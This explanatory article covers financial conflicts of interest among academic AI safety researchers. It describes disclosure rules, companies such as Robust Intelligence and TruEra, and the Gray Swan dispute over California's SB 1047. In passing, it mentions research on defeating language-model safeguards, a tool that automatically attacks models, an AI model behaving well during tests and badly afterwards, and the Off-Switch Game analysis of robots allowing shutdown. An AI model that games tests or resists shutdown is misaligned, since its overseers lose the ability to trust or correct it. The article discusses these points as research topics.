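# Startup equity, consulting and advisory roles held by academic AI safety researchers

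## Kinds of stake and paid role, and when they create a conflict of interest

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Universities do a good part of this work, and some of the professors involved also found startups, own shares in companies, consult for AI developers or sit on advisory boards. Few people outside the industry can judge how dangerous a new AI model is, so legislators, journalists and courts turn to those few for advice, and AI companies want the same people as founders and advisers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) lists what a company can get from a university partner: public trust, a higher perceived value, access to public funding and a route to future employees. The academics can get large private datasets, expensive equipment and sometimes a good deal of money. Experts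 without company ties are not easy to find. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) cites earlier studies of academics in general, which found that senior scientists with many publications and grants are also the most likely to have industrial partners.

### How each arrangement pays

A founder's stake is equity, which means ownership of part of a company, either as shares or as options to buy shares. Founders get it at the start, when the company is worth almost nothing, and pay very little for it. The shares usually vest, which means that they become the founder's own in steps. A common schedule lasts four years, with nothing vesting in the first year, so a professor who leaves after two years would keep about half. When the company later raises money by issuing new shares to investors, existing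 shareholders own a smaller percentage, which is called dilution. Dilution doesn't necessarily make them poorer, because a smaller percentage of a more valuable company can be worth more. Founders can't easily sell their stake until another firm buys the company or its shares trade on a stock exchange, because there may be no buyer. Until then, the stake's value is an estimate based on the price the last investors paid.

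Startups also pay advisers in equity, partly because they are short of cash. The grant is much smaller, commonly less than one percent of the company, and it vests faster, often monthly over a year or two. It tends to come as options, whose value rises and falls by a larger percentage than the share price. For example, an option to buy a share for $1 yields a gain of $1 when the share is worth $2. If the share rises 10%, to $2.20, the gain rises 20%, to $1.20. An adviser who works only a few hours a month can therefore care quite a lot about news that affects the company's value.

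Companies pay consultants by the hour, day or month for work such as testing a model or reviewing a safety plan. The fee does not rise or fall with the company's value, but the consultant has a financial interest in being hired again. Consulting agreements also tend to require confidentiality, which can prevent a researcher from telling the public something they know about a model.

Expert testimony is consulting for one side of a lawsuit. The expert writes a report, answers the other side's lawyers under oath, sometimes testifies at trial, and charges by the hour. Legal ethics rules in most US states forbid a fee that depends on the verdict, so an expert witness has no direct stake in who wins. But lawyers choose their experts, and they rarely choose one whose opinion would hurt the client. Witnesses before a legislature, by contrast, normally receive no fee.

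Advisers who take no money can still get something of value, such as early access to a model, free computing time, flights and hotels, or jobs for their students. The Department of Energy's *Financial Assistance Regulations* (2026), which apply to researchers who take that department's grants, define "other support" to include office space, equipment and staff that an outside body provides for someone's research, whether or not they have a monetary value. Free computing time from an AI company seems to fit this definition. Job offers and patent income are also ties, and Hagendorff and Meding name both among the channels through which industry can bias research.

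The kind of company matters as much as the kind of payment. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable general AI models. A safety-tool company sells testing, monitoring or protection for AI systems, often to those labs. If a legislature required an outside audit of every large model before release, the lab would have to pay for the audit and perhaps delay a product, while the safety-tool company might gain a customer legally required to buy one. So, to a first approximation, the law would hurt a professor with shares in the lab and benefit one with shares in the safety-tool company. The 2024 dispute over the startup Gray Swan and California's AI bill SB 1047 concerned a stake in a safety-tool company.

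The approximation is wrong fairly often. A large lab may welcome a costly rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford. A safety-tool company can lose business from a law that lets labs do all their testing in-house, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with labs because they are its customers. Research results can affect sales too. Evidence that models are easy to break helps companies sell protection, while evidence that models are robust helps labs sell the models. Knowing only that a professor has a stake in AI therefore tells a reader very little about which outcomes would benefit the professor. The reader also needs to know what the company sells and what the particular bill would require.

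### Conflict, apparent conflict and misconduct

Bosten and Kleinberg take their definition of a conflict of interest from Davis and Stark's *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001). Under this definition, a person has a conflict of interest if they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and they have a special interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise of judgment in that relationship". An interest here is "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that tends to make the person's judgement less reliable than it would normally be.

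An interest creates a conflict only when the person holding it owes someone impartial judgement. A company's lobbyist has a large interest in a bill but no conflict, because the lobbyist owes the legislators no such judgement. A professor who owns part of the same company and testifies as an independent expert does have a conflict, because the legislators expect impartial judgement. The case is less clear if the professor starts by saying that they are there as the company's founder. The legislators can then discount the advice, but they may still hear it as a professor's more than a founder's. How far the duty extends is also debatable. Readers of a scientific journal rely on the author's judgement, as does the agency that paid for the study, but it is less clear whether people who follow a professor on social media do too.

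Loyalty and emotion count as interests, so someone can have a conflict with no money involved. A researcher who has spent ten years warning of AI catastrophe has an interest of this kind, and so does one whose closest friends work at a frontier lab. Conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with money, presumably because universities can ask researchers to report dollar amounts but have no comparable measure of loyalty.

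Taken literally, the definition covers many people. Bosten and Kleinberg hold that any academic who also has a company affiliation has a conflict by definition. They found at least one industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 language technology papers from 2000 to 2024. They call their reading strict and accept that others are plausible. The count may be too low for founders and advisers, because it relies on the affiliations that authors list on their papers, and a professor with founder's shares may list only the university. Hagendorff and Meding acknowledge the same gap in their own count of machine-learning papers.

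The Department of Energy distinguishes actual, potential and apparent conflicts. A conflict is actual when a researcher already has a financial interest that could directly and significantly affect the funded project. It is potential when such an interest may arise later, for instance because the researcher has applied for a job at the company. It is apparent when a reasonable outsider might see a conflict even though there is none. For example, a professor who has given away all their shares could have an apparent conflict if their photograph is still on the startup's website. Washington University in St. Louis and several university associations objected that "apparent" was too vague without a definition. The department kept the word and replied that its common understanding was enough. The objection was reasonable, since two reasonable outsiders can disagree about whether the same unpaid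 advisory role looks like a conflict.

None of these situations is misconduct, which requires an act such as inventing data. As Bosten and Kleinberg stress, a person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, so discovering a researcher's stake does not establish wrongdoing. Under *Chapter IX*, the part of the National Science Foundation's grant guide that sets standards for universities, university reviewers handle conflicts and the agency's inspector general investigates alleged misconduct. In a middle case, an interest biases someone's judgement without their noticing. Hagendorff and Meding cite medical studies in which doctors denied that financial incentives biased them but showed the bias anyway, and they add that this need not reflect a lack of integrity. A researcher's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence that their judgement is unbiased.

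### What a US university asks of a professor with a startup

US universities generally let professors start companies, and the NSF encourages academics to work with industry while warning that this raises the risk of conflicts. Universities commonly limit how many days full-time faculty may spend on outside work, often to about one a week. The limit is meant to prevent conflict of commitment, which the Department of Energy defines as conflicting obligations to several employers or other entities. Its examples include promising more time than the university's policy allows. University associations told the department that institutions cannot reasonably monitor individual commitments, and the department answered that policies on conflicts of interest and of commitment rely on researchers' own reports.

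Federal funders set the minimum that a professor must report to the university, and their thresholds differ. The best-known rule, 42 CFR Part 50 Subpart F, covers research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other Public Health Service agencies. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a researcher must report a company that has paid them more than $5,000 over the past twelve months. If the company is publicly traded, the value of the researcher's shares counts towards the same $5,000. If it is private, the researcher must report any equity, even a single share or option. The holdings of a spouse and dependent children also count. Researchers must report when they apply for the grant, every year, and within thirty days of acquiring anything new.

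An AI researcher is more likely to have a grant from the NSF, where the threshold is higher. Equity is exempt if it is worth no more than $10,000 and makes up no more than 5% of the company. Payments are exempt up to $10,000 over twelve months. The NSF added "venture or other capital financing" to its list of interests in 2023, and the University of Oregon's *Financial Conflict of Interest Agency Regulations*, a guide for its researchers, warns that founders may therefore have to give details of their startup's investors. The NSF thresholds were still in force in late November 2026. The agency had drafted a replacement for the entire NSF guide that contains them, but the draft was still open for public comment when FASEB, a federation of 21 scientific societies, submitted its *NSF GFA Revision Comments* (2026) on November 24.

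The Department of Energy adopted the $5,000 threshold and the rule that any equity in a private company counts, effective August 17, 2026. Researchers have 15 days to report a new financial interest. Older grants keep their old terms until the department amends them, according to its *Interim Conflict of Interest Policy Requirements for Financial Assistance* (2026).

These differences matter most for advisers who receive small amounts of stock. Someone who holds 0.25% of a private startup valued at $2 million has a $5,000 stake, which they would have to report with an NIH grant or a new Department of Energy grant, but not with an NSF grant. A founder with 10% would have to report it under all of these rules, even if the shares are worthless, because the stake exceeds 5%. All of this assumes that the company's business is related to the professor's work. The Public Health Service and Department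 of Energy rules exempt retirement funds and mutual funds as long as the researcher does not pick the investments, so a professor whose pension fund owns Google shares does not have to report them under those rules.

After a researcher reports an interest, a university official decides whether it is a conflict by asking whether it could directly and significantly affect the design, conduct or reporting of the funded research. If it could, the university draws up a management plan. Examples of measures in the eCFR text include telling readers and audiences about the interest, appointing an independent monitor, changing the research plan, taking the researcher off part of the project, selling the shares, and ending the relationship with the company. For the founder of a safety-tool company, a plan might bar them from testing the company's product with grant money and require them to disclose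 the shares in every paper. The NSF gives a similar list, but it also allows the university's reviewers to let the research go ahead without conditions if conditions would be ineffective or unfair, and if scientific progress, technology transfer or public welfare outweighs the possible harm.

The rule for health research also applies when someone fails to report an interest that turns out to be a conflict. The university then has 120 days to review the project and determine whether bias affected it.

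Outsiders can learn little about these stakes and roles. Under the Public Health Service rule, a university must either publish certain conflicts on its website or disclose them within five business days to anyone who asks, giving the researcher's name, the company and an approximate value. This requirement covers only senior staff on a project, and only interests that the university has judged to be conflicts with that project. If the company is a private startup, the university may state that the value "cannot be readily determined" instead of giving a figure.

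### Why the rules do not reach political advocacy

The official assesses financial interests only in relation to funded research. A professor who writes to a state senator about an AI bill is not designing, conducting or reporting a federally funded study, so the official does not assess whether the professor's stake conflicts with that letter, however large the stake. The University of California's policy is also tied to research. Investigators disclose personal financial interests that the work on a sponsored project would reasonably appear to affect.

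A professor might have an NSF grant for proofs about small neural networks and also own a tenth of a company that sells AI audits. A reviewer could properly find that the proofs will not affect the company's finances. The professor could then urge lawmakers to make audits compulsory, and the NSF policy would not apply. Even a strict management plan might not cover this advocacy, because a duty to disclose the shares "when presenting or publishing the research" does not extend to an opinion piece.

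Funders would find it hard to close the gap, because their power comes from the grant and covers little beyond it. A university that vetted its professors' political statements for financial interests would soon face a dispute over academic freedom, and a public university would also have to consider the First Amendment. A university could adopt a milder rule that asks professors to mention relevant shares whenever they speak on policy. The federal rules would allow this, since they set only a minimum. Where no such rule exists, the audience, such as the committee that hears the testimony or the newspaper that prints the article, has to demand disclosure.

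### A hypothetical example

In this invented example, a professor co-founds a safety-tool company and receives 10% of it. The company raises money twice, and each time the new investors end up with 20% of the shares. Her stake shrinks by a fifth in each round, to 6.4% (10% × 0.8 × 0.8). The last investors valued the whole company at $200 million, which makes her stake worth $12.8 million on paper.

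Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require outside tests of large AI models, and passing it would raise the company's value by 10%, to $220 million. Her stake would gain $1.28 million. If she had instead founded a company whose value the bill would cut by 10%, she would lose the same amount.

A colleague consults for the company one day a week over a 39-week academic year, at $4,000 a day, and earns $156,000 whether or not the bill passes. A third professor joined early as an adviser and received 0.25% of the company, which the same two rounds of dilution have reduced to 0.16%. That stake is worth $320,000 on paper, and the bill would add $32,000. The adviser's stake is therefore worth about twice the consultant's annual fees, but the adviser would gain only a fortieth as much from the bill as the founder would.

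The $12.8 million figure overstates what the founder's stake is worth to her. Investors in startups usually hold preferred shares, which give them first claim on the money when somebody buys the company, so the founders may get nothing if the sale price is low. Some of her shares may not have vested, and she probably could not sell the rest this year.

She gains the $1.28 million only if the bill passes, and one professor seldom decides that. If her testimony raised the chance of passage by one percentage point, her expected gain from testifying would be $12,800, about what her colleague earns from three days of consulting. That is a much weaker incentive than the $1.28 million suggests. But if the shares came to light after the hearing, the small expected gain would probably do little to protect her reputation, because news reports would cite $12.8 million.

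The consultant also has money at stake. He will earn another $156,000 next year only if the company rehires him, and he puts that income at risk if he publicly opposes a bill the company badly wants.

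## Up to spring 2024: safety and security researchers found companies

Professors who studied how AI systems fail were founding companies several years before their shares became a political issue. Yaron Singer of Harvard and Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon each founded one in 2019 that sold tools based on their research. Dawn Song and Pieter Abbeel, of the University of California, Berkeley, had also published on the safety or security of AI, but Song's company sold privacy technology and Abbeel's sold software for warehouse robots. A law requiring businesses to test their AI systems could have brought customers to Singer and Datta, but it would probably have done much less for Song and Abbeel.

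### Robust Intelligence and TruEra

Singer joined Harvard in 2013 and wanted to prove mathematically that learning algorithms fail at some tasks. He told the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, in *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, that many people in industry and at universities still called his claims impossible after he had presented the mathematics. By the summer of 2019 he had tenure. He took unpaid leave and founded Robust Intelligence in California with his student Kojin Oshiba.

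The company sold what it called an AI firewall. According to NVIDIA's *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast*, this software wraps around a customer's models and constantly stress-tests them. Singer gave the example of an insurer whose model sets prices partly by age. If someone types the birth year 1985 into the age field, the model sets a price for a 1,985-year-old, but the firewall raises an alert. The software also checks whether a whole set of numbers is plausible. If air fares normally run from $100 to $2,000 and a batch arrives in Japanese yen, it detects that the values are far too high.

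These are elementary mistakes, and catching them is very different from the theory that Singer worked on at Harvard. Software can still catch common errors even if algorithms are proven to fail on some tasks. The company's marketing was bolder. Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* described the firewall as something that people had considered impossible until recently. The same page listed Singer's Harvard professorship next to his title as chief executive.

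Global Venturing reported that investors led by the venture capital firm Sequoia put in the first $14 million, when the company had 15 staff and 10 clients. By the time of the Calcalist interview, it had raised another $30 million and employed about 50 people, and the newspaper put its sales at tens of millions of dollars. The networking company Cisco, already an investor, announced in August 2024 that it was buying the startup. The price was undisclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024), so outsiders cannot work out what Singer's shares were worth. Cisco dates the acquisition to October 2024 and has since built its AI security product on the startup's technology.

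Datta came to the subject through research on fairness. In 2015 he published a study that found extensive gender bias in online advertising, according to insideHPC's *Genesis of a Model Intelligence Platform* (2021). He and his graduate student Shayak Sen then turned to explainability, the study of why a model produces a given answer. *Anupam Datta*, a biography on the website of his present employer, Snowflake, credits him with early work on Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. In explainability, the players are the model's inputs.

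Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 50 when it has no information about her, 70 with only her income, 60 with only her postcode, and 90 with both. Income adds 20 points if the model receives it first (from 50 to 70) and 30 points if it comes second (from 60 to 90). Income's Shapley value is the average, 25. Postcode adds either 10 or 20 points, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full 40 points between 50 and 90. A bank that sees postcode contributing 15 points can investigate whether the model is using it as a substitute for race.

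Datta and Sen spent more than a year discussing their research with people in industry before founding a company with Will Uppington, a business software executive. They first called it AI Lens and later renamed it TruEra. Its platform helped companies compare models during development and monitor them in use. The bank Standard Chartered ran an early pilot, and most of the other pilots were in finance and insurance. Datta was TruEra's president and chief scientist from 2019 and stayed on Carnegie Mellon's faculty until 2022, on leave for at least part of that time.

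In May 2024 Snowflake, a cloud data company, agreed to buy TruEra's platform and hired all three founders. Mergr's *Snowflake Acquires Truera* dates the deal to May 22. Snowflake told its customers that the technology could help them show they were complying with AI regulations. New rules would make that a stronger selling point.

### Why they chose a company

insideHPC describes Datta and Sen as increasingly frustrated that businesses could not or would not build tools against bias. When they talked to companies, they found that explainability and unfair bias had become pressing concerns, which suggested that someone would pay for a solution.

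A company can also work on systems that university researchers rarely see. A bank has little reason to let a graduate student examine its loan approval model, but it may give a supplier access under contract. Errors such as a birth year in an age field are far more common in live data than in the tidy datasets that researchers share. Finding such errors was part of how Robust Intelligence won customers. Singer said that the company emailed businesses it had never met, showed them failures in their own systems, and signed them up within three or four weeks.

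A more mundane reason to found a company is to hire long-term staff. PhD students write much of the software in a university group, and they leave when they graduate. A bank that relies on a monitoring tool needs someone who can fix it at short notice, for years. Venture capital pays for engineers to do this, and few research grants would.

Neither Datta nor Singer mentioned computing power in these interviews, though people often cite it as a reason for academics to move into industry. It was probably less important for them than for researchers who want to train large language models, because checking an insurer's pricing model takes much less computing power.

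Singer also told Calcalist that he had secretly dreamed for years of running a startup, so concern about AI failures may not have been his only motive. As a doctoral student he had interrupted his studies to found Bidwave, which tried to identify influential people on social media, and he said he had felt in his element there.

Supporters of safety startups also argue that investors can supply far more money than charities can, and that customers who stop paying give quick evidence that a tool doesn't work. They add that regulation may depend on such companies, since a legislature can only usefully require tests that somebody knows how to perform.

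### The objection that a company must sell what it studies

A company that depends on customers has to work on problems that customers will pay to solve. An insurer will pay to catch a wrong age because the error costs it money now. It has little reason to fund research into whether a future model could behave well during tests and badly afterwards, since most of the harm would fall on other people. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) lists this possibility among the problems that need new research, and cites estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The number of startups like TruEra could grow without adding much to this research.

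The second worry is that a company may overstate what its tests can show. Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Anyone who sells tests will be tempted to promise more, because customers want to hear that their models are safe.

Singer's comments on Zillow, a US property company, illustrate the difficulty on a smaller scale. Zillow stopped buying and reselling homes after its pricing model went badly wrong. Singer told Calcalist that his firewall could have detected the failure in advance, because Zillow had built the model on pre-pandemic data and then used it during the pandemic. He may be right, since software can detect a change in how long houses stay on the market, but the relevant change is easy to pick out afterwards. A journal reviewer would ask to see the firewall run on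 Zillow's data, with a count of its false alarms. A founder can't be expected to provide that in a newspaper interview, but readers may give the claim extra weight because a Harvard professor made it.

Selling the company also creates a conflict of interest. TruEra began as an independent firm that evaluated other companies' models. Snowflake, which sells its own AI services, bought it partly so that customers could evaluate applications built with those services. Customers may well get a better product, but their evaluation tool now comes from a company that wants its AI services to score well.

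Universities have distorting incentives too. Academics need publications, and a new way to break a model usually makes a more exciting paper than a tool that prevents ordinary errors, even though a bank using the tool doesn't care whether it is novel. The case for a company seems fairly strong for bias and data errors, because customers can see the harm and suffer some of it. It is much weaker for rare or distant dangers, because a customer that has had no disaster cannot tell whether the product prevented one.

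Founders can limit pressure from investors, though not from customers, by registering their company as a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

### Song and Abbeel, whose companies sold something else

Song's research covers deep learning, security and blockchain (the technology behind cryptocurrencies), according to USENIX's *Dawn Song, Oasis Labs and University of California, Berkeley*. She also co-wrote, with Dan Hendrycks and others, a 2020 paper on robustness that examined how well models perform on data unlike their training data. So she had done technical work on AI safety before she signed any call for regulation.

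Her company drew on a different part of her work. According to IQ.wiki, an online cryptocurrency encyclopedia and not a strong source, she and three co-founders started Oasis Labs in 2018 to give people control of their data. *Prof. Dawn Song*, a page from the Berkeley research centre RDI, calls her the company's founder and chief executive as well as a professor. In May 2024, Song was president of Oasis Labs.

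Abbeel co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), a well-known safety paper about whether a robot would let a person turn it off. In its model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, letting them decide is worth 6 on average, because they will stop the action whenever it would do harm. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to let them switch it off. The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes or the robot becomes too confident.

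Covariant, which made AI software for warehouse robots, sold none of this. The World Economic Forum's *Pieter Abbeel* lists Abbeel as both a Berkeley professor and Covariant's co-founder and chief scientist. Covariant's customers presumably wanted reliable machines, but a law on testing large language models would not obviously have helped or hurt the company.

### What the founders declared in *Science*

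Song and Abbeel co-wrote, with 23 others, the *Science* article published on May 20, 2024. They argued that regulators should make frontier AI developers give outside auditors deep access to their models from the start of development and demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They also argued that governments should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

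The authors' version of the article declares outside roles in its acknowledgments. Seven authors report a present or past role at a company.

| Author | Affiliation on the title page | Company role declared |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | President of Oasis Labs |
| Pieter Abbeel | UC Berkeley | Co-founder of Covariant; investment partner at AIX Ventures |
| Trevor Darrell | UC Berkeley | Co-founder of Prompt AI |
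| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Chief technology officer of Mobileye |
| Jeff Clune | University of British Columbia; Vector Institute | Senior research adviser to Google DeepMind |
| Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | Post at Google DeepMind, which she joined after the manuscript was written |
| Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto and two research institutes | Senior policy adviser to OpenAI, 2018 to 2023 |

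The table shows what the authors declared in their own version of the paper. The version published in *Science* is definitive, and its competing-interests statement may differ.

Some authors also disclosed roles outside companies. David Krueger reported that he had been a research director for a British government AI task force and had joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit. Ashwin Acharya reported advising the Civic AI Security Program.

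The title page lists all seven authors under universities or research institutes and does not indicate the company roles. The only "corporation" on the page is RAND, a non-profit. Bosten and Kleinberg's method would have counted no industry affiliations among the 25 authors, although two declared they had co-founded companies and a third was president of a company she had founded.

The declarations also lack detail. They list roles but not shareholdings, so a reader cannot tell whether Abbeel owned 1% or 20% of Covariant. Song's entry omits that she founded Oasis Labs, which matters because founders usually own far more than executives who join later. Hadfield gave dates going back to 2018, while most of the others listed only current positions. Fourteen authors have no entry, and the acknowledgments don't state that they had nothing to declare.

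The company roles give little reason to distrust the recommendations of Bengio and colleagues. They want the strictest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and want to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. Oasis Labs and Covariant were very unlikely to train anything on that scale. Google DeepMind does build such systems, so Clune and Dragan were supporting rules that could burden a company they had ties to. Abbeel's position at AIX Ventures is harder to assess, because the effect on him would depend on which AI companies the fund had invested in.

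Many more of the authors had a different interest. The article calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Academics who work on those subjects could expect to receive some of that money, whether or not they had founded a company. The authors didn't list this as an interest, and researchers seldom do, but readers could work it out for themselves, which they could not do with Abbeel's role at Covariant.

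The article also shows that signing a call for regulation is little evidence that a founder works on safety. Its references include the safety papers by Song and Abbeel described above but nothing by Darrell or Shalev-Shwartz, which is weak evidence that those two signed without working on safety themselves. Mobileye makes driver-assistance technology, and avoiding accidents is a large part of that work, but a crash is a very different danger from the loss of human control over AI that the article warns about.

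Abbeel's declaration went out of date in a little over three months. At the end of August, Amazon announced that it was hiring him and his two co-founders, along with about a quarter of Covariant's staff. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon hires founders of AI robotics startup Covariant* (2024) reports that Amazon also took a non-exclusive license to Covariant's AI models. GeekWire reported that Covariant would keep operating independently. A founder in a deal like this can keep shares in the startup while drawing a salary from a much larger company. Readers of the *Science* article that autumn would have found Covariant beside Abbeel's name and no mention of Amazon.

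## Summer 2024: Gray Swan, SB 1047 and Dan Hendrycks's divestment

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote Song's 2020 paper on robustness, runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. In the summer of 2024 he was campaigning for SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a safety-tool company that had just launched. Critics argued that the law could bring his company customers. On July 25 Gray Swan announced that he would give up his entire stake.

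### CAIS, its Action Fund and Gray Swan

CAIS became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. US tax law restricts lobbying by charities, so CAIS set up a separate organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, to work directly on legislation.

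The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps write a bill and lobbies for it. The bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047.

Accounts of CAIS's role in drafting the bill differ. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Wiener had asked the sponsors to help flesh out an earlier statement of intent. Calvin said they gave technical advice, and Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The online magazine Pirate Wires said the Action Fund effectively wrote the bill. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credits Hendrycks with a big role in drafting it. All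 three accounts could be roughly true, since a group can supply much of a bill's wording while the senator decides what stays in. None of the three sources attributes a specific clause to Hendrycks.

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University on defeating the safeguards of language models. Two professors there, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, founded it with Hendrycks and Andy Zou, a doctoral student. Its first two products were Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's model to find weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist such attacks. It had a customer before its public launch. Pirate Wires reported a contract worth about £129,000 with the UK government for work on "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement".

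### When outside audits became compulsory

As of June 2024, SB 1047 applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the computing threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that then existed. Developers of such models would have had to write a safety protocol, test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

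The dispute over Hendrycks's shares was mostly about a different requirement, the outside audit, which changed several times. Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists eleven later versions.

In the spring, outside audits were voluntary under SB 1047. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for an April 2 hearing, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division would accredit outside parties, who could certify that a developer was following the Division's standards. Developers had to conduct audits only "as appropriate". The bill's text in early June still described the accreditation process as optional.

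The Assembly privacy committee then proposed compulsory audits. From January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model or using it commercially. The committee also proposed removing an exemption that let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. Wiener accepted the amendments at the June 18 hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). A lobbyist for the Action Fund registered its support for the bill at the hearing.

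CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) collects the official summaries of successive versions of the bill. The summary matching the July 3 text calls for annual audits, still starting in 2028. The August amendments moved the start to January 1, 2026. They also abolished the Frontier Model Division, moved its main duties to an existing state agency, and required that agency to write binding rules for auditors. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Action Fund, explains the other changes and the new penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresent their findings. It does not mention the earlier start date, which would have mattered to a company selling to auditors or developers.

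| Version | Outside audit | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Voluntary | Whether the developer followed the Frontier Model Division's standards |
| June 20 | Compulsory from 2028, with a certificate needed before release | Whether the developer met its duties under the bill |
| July 3 | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Whether the developer met the bill's requirements |
| August 19 | Compulsory every year from 2026, with a published report | Whether the developer met its duties, and how good its internal controls were |

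This order of events weakens the claim that Hendrycks designed a market for his own company. Audits were voluntary in the versions of the bill that the Action Fund helped write, and an Assembly committee's amendments later made them compulsory. The sponsors may have encouraged the change, since committees often consult them, but the committee's analysis describes the amendment as the committee's own. However, Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2, when it already required audits.

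### The charge and Hendrycks's replies

In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, published in Pirate Wires, Gorrell (2024) argued that Hendrycks could make money from a market he had helped to create. By Gorrell's account, Wiener contacted CAIS about regulation, and CAIS then created the Action Fund, which helped to write the bill. Hendrycks defended the bill online and testified for it. The bill required outside audits of large models, and Gray Swan sold tools that could produce the evidence a developer would need to pass one. Gorrell also argued that if Gray Swan's tests became the standard way of judging safety, the company would gain great power over the AI industry.

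One copy of the article is dated June 19, 2024, which cannot be right for the current text, because Gorrell describes the July 2 testimony. The date may be a typo for July 19, a Friday, which would fit the article's statements that Gray Swan launched "on Tuesday" and that Hendrycks replied to critics "on Wednesday". If so, the launch was on July 16, two weeks after the testimony. Until then Gray Swan was in stealth, working without publicity, so legislators were unlikely to learn of the stake unless somebody told them. Pirate Wires does not report whether anyone did.

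The magazine corrected the article twice, though neither correction affects the main argument. The first version mistakenly said that the Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors, an understandable error because the June text had put the Division in charge of accrediting them. The other correction came from Calvin, who said that Wiener had approached CAIS before the Action Fund existed and had asked the Fund to co-sponsor the bill only afterwards.

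Hendrycks replied on X, comparing the audits in the bill to those of the accounting firm PwC, which check "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not whether the testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the bill's audits, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any such work at Gray Swan or elsewhere.

Gorrell answered that a firm like PwC can only audit data already collected, and that a tool like Shade could collect it, so Gray Swan could profit without auditing anyone. He also objected that Hendrycks had described the company's intentions without ruling anything out, and that Hendrycks called himself an adviser when Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

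The comparison with accounting is only partly right. If a developer's protocol requires 500 attempts to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, an auditor can count them in the logs, much as an accountant checks invoices. The bill made this kind of checking easier by requiring protocols specific enough for an outsider to see whether the developer had followed them. But under the version that finally passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the auditor had to check compliance with the whole list of duties, including the duty to use a testing procedure that took "reasonable care" to evaluate the risk. If all 500 attempts were crude, the auditor would have to judge whether the testing was good enough to count as reasonable care, and an auditor without technical expertise would probably need help to do that.

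Gorrell's point about test data is the strongest part of his case, and it doesn't depend on the audits. The spring versions of the bill, which left outside audits voluntary, already required developers to test their models. Developers would have had to write or buy software for this. Hendrycks's replies, at least as Pirate Wires quotes them, did not address the possibility that they would buy it.

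### The statement of July 25

Gray Swan (2024) responded in a public statement that it took no position on SB 1047 and that its employees were free to express their own views. The company said it was not a compliance auditing company, would not become one, and would not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It described its business model as independent of the bill because it wanted to sell security tools to AI developers of every size. It also said that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would continue as an unpaid adviser without equity.

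The company's unqualified promise about auditing was firmer than what Hendrycks had written on X. Gorrell had complained that Hendrycks spoke only of intentions. But the company did not promise to refuse customers who wanted to use Shade for the tests the bill would require. Such a promise would have been odd for a company that sells tests, and hard to keep, since customers need not explain why they are testing a model.

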